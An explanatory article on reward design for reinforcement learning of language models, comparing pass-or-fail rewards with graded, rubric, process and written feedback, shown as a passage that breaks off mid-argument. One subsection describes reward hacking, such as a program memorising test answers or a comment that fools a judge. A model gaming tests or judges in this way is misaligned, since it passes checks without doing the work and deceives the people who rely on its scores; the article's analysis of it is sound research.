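# Rich Feedback versus Pass-or-Fail Reward in Reinforcement Learning

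## What a reward signal is and how it can be made richer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and changing the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving mathematics problems, writing programs and following instructions. The reward is usually a single number for a whole answer, often just 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call this an information bottleneck in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They and a growing number of other researchers want to give the model more to learn from, such as several separate scores, lists of written criteria, or an explanation of what went wrong.

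### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. One complete output for a task is called an attempt, or rollout. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same task can produce different attempts.

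Training uses those differences. In an example from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a model attempts the same mathematics problem eight times, and a checker, which is a program that tests attempts, marks each one right or wrong. A checker might compare the final answer with a stored one or run a piece of code on test inputs. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the right attempts become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but it must sometimes produce one itself.

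Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update from the goal of making the average reward as high as possible. The direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R$ the reward of an attempt, $x$ the task, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. In words: for each token of an attempt, find the change in the weights that would make that token more likely at that point, multiply it by the attempt's reward, and add up the results. The average runs over many sampled attempts.

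With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed attempt would contribute nothing to this sum. In practice the software first subtracts a baseline, a typical score for the task, which reduces the noise in the estimate. What remains is the advantage: how much better the attempt did than the baseline. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues removed that model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by taking the average score of several attempts at the same task. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its simplest form the advantage of attempt $i$ is

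$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r).$$

Shao and colleagues also divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped this division because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

Suppose four attempts at one task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed attempt has −0.25. Every token gets the advantage of its whole attempt, so detours and lucky guesses in the successful attempt get +0.75, and good lines in the failed attempts get −0.25. Over thousands of attempts these errors partly average out, because good lines turn up more often in successes than in failures. But a single update contains no information about which parts of an attempt mattered, and working that out is called the credit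 assignment problem.

If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all four succeed, since 1 − 1 is also 0. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, about 81% of groups of four attempts are silent, and about 66% of groups of eight.

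Silent groups are common in real training data. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems for which other researchers had recorded how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 tries. The formula predicts that 59% of the problems would give no update with groups of four, and 44% with groups of eight. On about 11% of the problems, the model succeeded in all 64 tries or in none, and for those the formula predicts no update at any group size. Software can save computation by skipping silent groups and sampling other problems, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it never solves.

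### One failed program, six kinds of feedback

An invented example shows what else a training system could report. A model has to write a function that takes a school's marks, grouped by class, and returns the average mark of each class, or 0 for a class with no marks. The model's program divides the sum of each class's marks by the number of marks. Three of the ten tests include a class with no marks, and on those the program divides by zero and crashes.

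Under a binary reward the program scores 0. So does a program that consists of random characters.

A graded reward allows values between fail and pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define one as the share of tests that a program passes, which here is 0.7. If the four attempts in a group pass 7, 4, 4 and 1 of the ten tests, their mean score is 0.4 and their advantages are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. A binary reward would have given all four the same score and produced no update. It is less certain that the new update points in a useful direction, because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. The example program needs one extra condition and scores 0.7, while a program that rounds every average wrongly might need an equally small repair and score 0.

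A vector reward keeps several scores separate. The program might get 0 for correctness, 1 for format (it is a function with the requested name) and 0.8 for length. The training method still has to combine these scores into an update, and how it combines them matters. *GDPO* (2026), for example, rescales each reward separately before adding them.

A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights. For this task it could have four: correct averages for classes that have marks (weight 3), 0 for an empty class (3), no changes to the input data (1), and readable variable names (1). A checker could test some of these, but names need a judge, which is a language model that grades or criticises an attempt. The judge reads the program and the criterion "the variable names are readable" and answers yes or no. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language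 Models*, give the usual way to turn the verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \sum_k w_k \, s_k,$$

with $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ its score. The program misses only the criterion on empty classes, so it gets 5 points out of 8.

Rubrics for larger coding tasks can also cover how the model worked. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which concerns agents that repair software over many steps, the criteria may specify the relevant files or functions, the kind of edit needed, and the number of steps allowed. They may also include whether the agent avoids repeating useless tests.

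Even a detailed rubric may not give a detailed training signal, because adding up the points discards much of what the judge found. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward. A program that handled empty classes properly but got every other average wrong would also score 5 out of 8, and GRPO would treat the two programs identically.

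A process reward scores the steps of an attempt. For example, a model might write four steps of reasoning before its code: it restates the task, then decides to go through the classes one at a time, divide each total by the number of marks, and collect the averages in a list. A grader might score these steps 1, 1, 0 and 1, which places the error in the third step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this ability to locate the error as the structural difference between a process reward and a reward for the outcome alone.

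The step scores are then converted into token advantages. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with step scores, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If the average step score in the group is 0.8, and we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the four steps have normalised scores of +0.2, +0.2, −0.8 and +0.2. Tokens in the first step then get an advantage of −0.2, in the second −0.4, in the third −0.6 and in the fourth +0.2. The faulty third step gets the largest penalty, but the sound steps before it are also penalised because their sums include its score.

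Written feedback is text about the attempt. Here it could be the error message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash. Hübotter and colleagues train on messages of this form, modelled on those of the programming site LeetCode. A programmer could repair the function from this message in a few seconds, even though it gives the location of the crash and not its cause. The division works for every class that has marks, but the program needs to check for a class with no marks before dividing.

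Error messages are also hard to use in practice, because a learning algorithm can't average them or subtract one from another to get $A_i$. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, that written critiques may need extra processing before a learning algorithm can use them. One way to do that is distillation, which trains a model to match another model's probabilities for the next token. If a large model gives the word "empty" a 60% chance after "first check whether the class is" and a small model gives it 5%, distillation moves the small model's figure towards 60% and its probabilities for other words towards the large model's. Hübotter and colleagues replace the large model with a self-teacher, which is the policy itself with the error message added to its input. They train the policy to match the probabilities it gives when it has that feedback.

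### How many qualities, how often, and in what form

People who call feedback "rich", "dense" or "fine-grained" often don't distinguish between how many qualities it covers, how often it comes within an attempt, and whether it consists of numbers or words.

| Feedback | On the failed program | Qualities | How often | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0 | One | Once, at the end | Number |
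| Graded reward | 0.7 | One | Once, at the end | Number |
| Vector reward | Correctness 0, format 1, length 0.8 | Three | Once, at the end | Numbers |
| Rubric | Met, not met, met, met | Four | Once, at the end | Numbers, from written criteria |
| Process reward | 1, 1, 0, 1 | One | After each step | Numbers |
| Written feedback | Error type, line number and input | Not fixed | Once, at the end | Words |

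The rows show common arrangements, and designers can mix them. A process reward can be one-dimensional, as in the example, where each step gets a single mark for soundness. A vector reward can be given just once, at the end of the attempt. A judge could also write a comment after every step.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, separately varied how many qualities were scored and how often. In one experiment they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, scoring only toxicity. One version got a single score for the whole text, while the other got a score after each sentence equal to the change in toxicity that sentence caused. These changes add up to the whole-text score apart from a constant, so the two versions had essentially the same total reward but received it at different times. Toxicity was measured as the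 worst of four outputs for each test prompt, averaged over the prompts. It fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-text score and 0.081 with the sentence scores. Scoring each sentence required more calls to the toxicity detector.

Their other experiment, on long answers to questions, scored three kinds of error, each at a different frequency. The model got a relevance score for each part of a sentence and a factual accuracy score for each sentence. It got a completeness score only at the end, which makes sense because no one can tell what an answer has left out until it is finished.

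If a rubric beats a pass-or-fail reward, the cause might be the number of criteria, the partial credit they allow, or the use of a judge instead of a checker. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot show which of them helped.

### When the score and the goal come apart

Feedback of any form only stands in for what the designers want. In the example, they want a function that works for any school, but they measure whether it passes ten particular tests. The test score is a proxy reward, a measured signal used in place of the real goal. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy without getting closer to that goal, or while moving further from it. For example, a program could store the answers to the ten tests and return the right one whenever it recognised the input. It would score 1 but be useless to every school outside the tests. The designers can't distinguish this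 from learning by looking at the reward alone, so they need a test that played no part in training.

According to Shen and colleagues, fixed rules have loopholes in format, length and test cases, while judges can be swayed by long-windedness and flattery. Richer feedback could reduce these weaknesses or add to them. In the example, a criterion against stored answers would close one loophole, but the judge applying it might believe a code comment claiming that the program handles every case.

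The case for richer feedback therefore depends on whether a model learns more from it than from a single number, for the same number of attempts or the same computing time, and on whether richer feedback is easier to game.

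## How much a pass-or-fail reward tells the learner

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, even when the attempt took a lot of computing to produce, while a written comment can hold thousands of bits. A common argument for richer feedback is that a model trained on comments should therefore learn more from the same attempts. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument is much weaker in assuming that more bits mean more learning.

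### Bits per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Surprising answers carry more. An event of probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 1 bit for a one-in-two event and 6.6 bits for a one-in-a-hundred event. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. The average over the two is the entropy of the result:

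$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information on average, 1 bit per attempt, when the probability of passing is $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but only about one attempt in a hundred passes. Each failure carries less than 0.02 bits because it was nearly certain beforehand, so the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

Showing the model the right answer usually gives it more information than a pass-or-fail reward does. If a task has a single right answer and the model gave it probability $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the model doesn't have to find the answer itself first. For a task the model passes half the time, that is 1 bit, the same as the pass-or-fail result. If the model passes one time in a hundred, the answer provides 6.6 bits, while the pass-or-fail result provides 0.08 on average. At one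 in ten thousand, the figures are 13.3 and 0.0015. Pass-or-fail results also provide little information on very easy tasks. A model that passes 99% of the time gets the same 0.08 bits per attempt as one that passes 1% of the time.

The entropy of the result also limits what it can reveal about anything else, such as where a mistake lies. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on written feedback for individual reasoning steps, puts this as

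$$I(R;Z) \le H(R) \le 1 \text{ bit},$$

where $R$ is a binary reward, $Z$ is the correct reasoning, and $I(R;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$. Suppose an attempt has sixteen steps and any one of them could be the faulty one. Finding it takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, and the result supplies at most one. Training has to make up the difference over many attempts.

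### Bits per token

Those bits also take a lot of compute to obtain. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares the compute they take with that of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pretraining the model gets information at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits of new information for most of training.

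In reinforcement learning, the model gets a result only after it finishes a whole attempt. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics test, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, one bit per attempt is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord assumes a million tokens per attempt for agents that work on long software tasks, which makes the gap about a hundred times larger.

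*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. One of its runs used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, on 5.3 million attempts, which is less than a megabyte by the same count.

If reinforcement learning delivers as little information as these totals imply, a very small set of weights should have room for all of it. The company's researchers tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest standard LoRA has about 3 million weights, and in reinforcement learning it did as well as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on large datasets, where every token carries information, small LoRAs did worse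 than full training. The bit count therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, how much a model takes in.

Ord qualifies this comparison in several ways. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less under either kind of training. Some bits are also more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

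### Bits in written advice

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, extend the count to text. A judge that scores an attempt from 1 to 10 can send at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A reward model that outputs a 16-bit number can send at most 16. Advice of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, has a ceiling of

$$1{,}024 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 1{,}024 \times 17.2 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits},$$

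more than 5,000 times the capacity of the 1-to-10 score.

This figure measures capacity, not useful content, as Ye and colleagues stress. Natural language is redundant, and the advice may be irrelevant. A string of 1,024 random tokens would reach the ceiling but teach the model nothing. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token for ordinary text, 1,024 tokens of advice would carry about 3,000 bits, many of them about its wording.

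One experiment varied the capacity of the feedback. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and the tasks were open-ended requests from real users. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, assessed the attempts. One version of the policy was trained with GRPO on a score from 1 to 10. The others were trained by distillation from a copy of the initial model with some text added to its input. GPT-4o then graded the trained models on new requests.

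| What the training used | Grade |
|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 |
| One of ten fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 |
| Full critique of the attempt | 67.9 |
| Rubric only, with no comment on the attempt | 68.1 |
| General advice drawn from the critique | 68.6 |

The number of bits that each kind of feedback can carry is a poor guide to the order of the results, although some of the differences may be noise. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result for the ten fixed pieces of advice to their low capacity, 3.3 bits. The score has the same capacity and did 1.4 points better, though the training method also differed. The full critique can carry far more information but did only 0.2 points better than the score. The rubric contains no information about the attempt, yet the model trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with the critique.

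Feedback that can carry more information should matter most on tasks where quality comes in degrees. On a task with only right and wrong answers, one bit is enough to report the outcome. On an open-ended task, a judge may give ten answers the top score while preferring some of them to others, and training on the score loses those preferences. Ye and colleagues showed this in a simplified simulation with 200 possible outputs. When the target only separated right from wrong, a binary reward worked as well as direct access to the target. When the target had finer preferences and the reward had five levels, the model ended up giving equal probability to every output at the top level.

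### A few bits about the right thing

A pass-or-fail reward carries few bits, but training with it can work very quickly, so the number of bits does not decide how much a model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B to produce a particular film quote, which it initially did in 3.5% of attempts. With an essentially pass-or-fail reward, it made no visible progress for about 40 updates, then improved rapidly to 99.9%.

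The likely explanation is that these few bits concern the goal itself. When a model learns to predict a worked solution, most of the information it takes in is about the writer's word choice, layout and order of steps. Only a small part affects whether the answer is right, and nothing in the text marks which part. A pass-or-fail reward indicates only whether the attempt succeeded, and the credit it gives to irrelevant features tends to average out over many attempts.

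*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests how small a useful change to a model can be. The authors accept that $k$ attempts at a problem give at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits about how to do better. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which control how strongly a set of fixed random changes applies to those weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. Training made three passes through GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem on each pass. These 90,000 attempts gave at most 90,000 bits of reward.

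Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on solutions, using the same 13 numbers, raised it only to 83%, and Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the results of reinforcement learning. The model must have had most of the ability already, because 208 bits are too few to teach it arithmetic. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. In other experiments in the same paper, the same model scores 88.2% on this test before training, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. The gains on harder material are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all the weights.

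The arithmetic is still correct, but these points undermine the assumption that more bits mean more learning. They weaken the comparison with pretraining most, because most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with the task. Written feedback is harder to judge because a good critique, like a reward, is about the goal. It might therefore give the learner more useful bits than a reward does, but its length isn't evidence of that.

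A few well-aimed bits are enough when the model is already close to the behaviour its designers want, but not to teach it a language from nothing. This is why developers pretrain models before they use reinforcement learning.

### Tasks the model almost never solves

The information argument is strongest when the pass rate is close to zero. The result of an attempt then carries almost no information, and in GRPO nearly every group contains only failures and gives no learning signal. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that if a model gives a correct answer hardly more probability than a uniform random guess would, making that answer more likely can take exponentially many updates. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, any method that uses only outcomes may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the original model.

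Clay and colleagues tried to get around this with a graded reward. For the film quote, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the quote, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. An output containing half the quote now scored higher than one containing none.

They also used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 for the right answer, 117. For the graded reward, a judge looked for five milestones, such as factoring the equation correctly and removing a solution that the model had counted twice. The milestones were worth up to 0.6 in total, with later ones worth more, and the right answer still scored 1. The graded reward also included deductions for repeating steps to collect credit.

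| Model and task | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quote | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quote | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quote | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quote | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The graded reward made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B and on the mathematics problem, because it let the model improve before it had many successes. But Qwen3-8B never produced the quote before training, and it still never did after training with either reward. The researchers also trained some models away from the target until they never produced it, and those stayed at 0% under both rewards. On the mathematics problem, one such model raised its average graded reward to about 0.6, the most it could get without the right answer, but it never gave the right answer.

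The initial pass rate alone doesn't predict when pass-or-fail training will stall. Training succeeded on the quote, which started at a 3.5% pass rate, but made almost no progress on the mathematics problem, which started at 3.9%.

The experiment's conditions favoured a graded reward. The researchers trained and tested on one quote or one problem at a time, and they needed a known solution to write the milestones. It is less clear where good milestones would come from for a problem that nobody has solved. The graded reward was still a single number at the end of each attempt, so the experiment supports more informative feedback but not written feedback in particular.

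### How much faster words can be

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out how quickly a learner can find good attempts from written feedback, without ever seeing the reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible description of the task that is detailed enough to determine the reward of every attempt. After each attempt, it drops the hypotheses that conflict with the feedback.

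Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on the earlier ones never settles the reward of the next. The reward of attempt $a$ is still unsettled after attempts $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if there are two hypotheses, $\eta$ and $\eta'$, for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, O, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{and}\quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \epsilon.$$

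Here $\ell$ is a penalty for conflict between a hypothesis and the feedback $O$, $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest expected penalty any hypothesis could get, $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward of $a$ under $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The condition on the left means that if $\eta'$ were true, the feedback so far would hardly count against $\eta$. The condition on the right means the two hypotheses still predict clearly different rewards for $a$. A low dimension means feedback on a few attempts is enough to work out the rewards of the rest.

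Their main example is a solution with a fixed number of steps, each with the same number of options. With ten steps and five options each, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, of which only one is correct. With a pass-or-fail reward, each failed attempt rules out only one combination, so in the worst case the learner has to try them all.

Now suppose the feedback gives the number of the first wrong step. The learner can change that step until the reported error moves to a later one, then keep the choice and repeat the process for the next error. It makes at most four wrong attempts per step, so it succeeds by the 41st attempt. It needs at most 11 attempts if the feedback also corrects the first mistake, and at most 2 if the feedback contains the whole solution. For $L$ steps with $|\mathcal{S}|$ options each, Xu and colleagues show that the difficulty grows at most as $|\mathcal{S}|^L$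 with pass-or-fail reward, $|\mathcal{S}|L$ with the position of the first error, and $L$ with its correction. The difficulty stays constant with the full solution.

The position of the first error has only eleven possible values, counting "no error", so it carries at most 3.5 bits, about as many as a score from 1 to 10. Reporting this position cuts the search from millions of attempts to 41 because it locates the problem, which a number can do as well as a sentence can.

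A language model rarely starts from such complete ignorance. If it got each of the ten steps right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 11% of attempts, which would give it many successes to learn from under a pass-or-fail reward. At 50% per step it would pass about one attempt in a thousand, and at 20%, which is blind guessing, one in ten million. The enormous advantage in the theory applies to tasks near the bottom of that range.

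More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure, written feedback is no harder to learn from than reward if the feedback lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. They also assume that the learner can tell when a comment conflicts with a hypothesis, and that the comments are not systematically misleading. In practice, a learner can misread a comment and reject the correct solution.

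*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses this danger with a method that tests its interpretation of each comment before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, the method succeeded 73% of the time within 20 tries and 86% within 60. The prompting methods it was compared with reached at most 42% and 48%.

These results concern a learner that uses earlier feedback to choose its next attempt, without changing its weights. Xu and colleagues tested their own algorithm on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it did better than ordinary prompting, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on reward. The theory for training is less developed. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues, for a simplified early stage of training, that reward alone can shape only a few aspects of a model's internal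 representation, and that learning to predict written feedback can shape others.

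## Whether a single number can state a goal

The objections to pass-or-fail rewards so far have concerned how quickly a model learns from them. Some researchers raise the more basic objection that no single number can express certain goals, however long the model trains. If they are right, designers sometimes need richer rewards just to specify what they want.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

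The disputed claim comes from Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In 2004 he proposed that every goal or purpose people have in mind can be understood as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives, which is the reward. The cumulative sum is the total over time, and the expected value is the average over chance events, such as the roll of a die or the random choice of a token. Researchers now call this claim the reward hypothesis, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

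Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later made a different claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), that abilities such as perception, planning and language can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. In their example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. They also pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose reward was 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By maximising only this reward, it mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

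This claim is about the abilities a system gains by pursuing a goal, while the reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express every goal. To use one of their examples, a system might become very clever by collecting round pebbles, even if some other goal could not be expressed as a reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real tasks have several goals. A self-driving car should arrive quickly, save energy and avoid hurting anyone. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of goals, but a weighted sum rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the better of the two extreme plans gets at least 5, while the balanced plan always gets 4. This problem comes from the weighted sum rather than from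 using one number. A designer who wants balance can use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which gives the plans 0, 0 and 4.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate scores let priorities change after training. If a trip scores 5 for speed and 2 for safety, the sum is 7. An owner who later decides that safety should count double can work out the trip's new value from the two scores, but not from the 7. An agent that receives separate scores can learn good behaviour for many possible priorities at once and switch between them almost immediately. This is a practical advantage even if a single number could express the owner's priorities at any given moment.

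A general argument for vector rewards is that methods built for one score can't handle several, whereas methods built for vectors also cover the scalar case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. This is true, but a vector alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. To choose between options scored (5, 2) and (3, 4), the agent needs a rule for comparing them. If that rule ranks all the options consistently enough, a single number can represent the ranking.

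### When one number is enough

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They prove that a scalar reward for each step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four of these, completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, temporal γ-indifference. People often violate such conditions, but Bowling and colleagues reply that the conditions apply to goals, not to how well people pursue them.

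Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Two goods that a person can't compare break this condition. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, suggest as examples happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a dollar, but a judge torn between justice and mercy may still be torn after either option improves slightly. Numbers can't represent this, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

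Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. According to Bowling and colleagues, every coherent goal satisfies this condition, but a grading method that seems reasonable can violate it. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two essays is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the essays rank A, B, C for clarity, B, C, A for accuracy and C, A, B for brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one. The judge's preferences therefore can't be represented by giving each essay a single score.

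Independence is a condition on preferences between gambles. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate, since only the fruit differs. A limit on average risk can break this condition, for example when a firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average accident risk to no more than 1% a day.

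| Plan | Average deliveries | Accident risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 2% | No |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin flip: drive fast or stay at home | 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Coin flip: drive slowly or stay at home | 3 | 0% | Yes |

The firm prefers driving slowly to driving fast. But if a coin flip decides whether the driver stays home or drives, the firm prefers that any driving be fast. A fixed penalty for each accident would give a consistent ranking, but it wouldn't impose the limit the firm wants.

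Vamplew and colleagues argue that an animal's hunger, thirst and pain are separate goals whose importance shifts with circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, answer that having several drives doesn't by itself rule out a scalar reward, because the reward for food, for example, can depend on how hungry the animal is. They see a bigger obstacle: many drives have lethal limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within a survivable range and gains nothing from maximising it.

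Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An absolute priority breaks this condition. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a designer who thinks any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than any safe outcome. Suppose the best safe outcome is worth 10, a modest one is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth $-L$. The designer prefers the modest outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome but carries a probability $\epsilon$ of catastrophe, so

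$$1 > (1-\epsilon)\cdot 10 - \epsilon L, \quad\text{which means}\quad L > \frac{9}{\epsilon} - 10.$$

For a one-in-a-million risk, $L$ has to be about 9 million. For one in a billion, it has to be about 9 billion, and no finite $L$ is large enough for every risk. This designer needs at least two numbers, compared in dictionary order, with the second score used only to break ties in the safety score. Hausner proved in 1954 that rankings that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence always have this dictionary form. If continuity also holds, one number is enough.

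Probably few designers want an absolute priority. Almost every action changes the risk of catastrophe slightly, so actions would rarely tie on safety and the other score would hardly ever matter. A designer who says "safety first" may be satisfied with a very large penalty for catastrophe, which a single number can express.

Temporal γ-indifference concerns the effect of the past. If the same step comes before two different histories, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, but it can't change the difference in any other way. In symbols, the value of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ has to be

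$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on everything that follows. A diner who likes variety breaks this condition. After pasta for lunch the diner wants soup for dinner, and after soup the diner wants pasta, so no fixed reward for pasta is right.

This last condition matters only if the reward depends on the latest step alone. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the other four conditions are enough, because the reward for each step can be how much that step changes the value of the history. Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward may require complete memory of the past. This is often easy to arrange for a language model, because a checker or judge can read the whole attempt before scoring it.

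### A task that no reward on states and actions captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. In a task equivalent to one of its examples, an agent moves back and forth between a left room and a right room, pressing a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press one colour in the left room and the other in the right, but doesn't care which is which.

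Let $x_R$ and $x_B$ be the total reward the agent gets over time from always pressing red or always pressing blue in the left room, and $y_R$ and $y_B$ the same for the right room. The two acceptable policies have values $x_R + y_B$ and $x_B + y_R$. The two unacceptable policies have values $x_R + y_R$ and $x_B + y_B$. But

$$(x_R + y_B) + (x_B + y_R) = (x_R + y_R) + (x_B + y_B),$$

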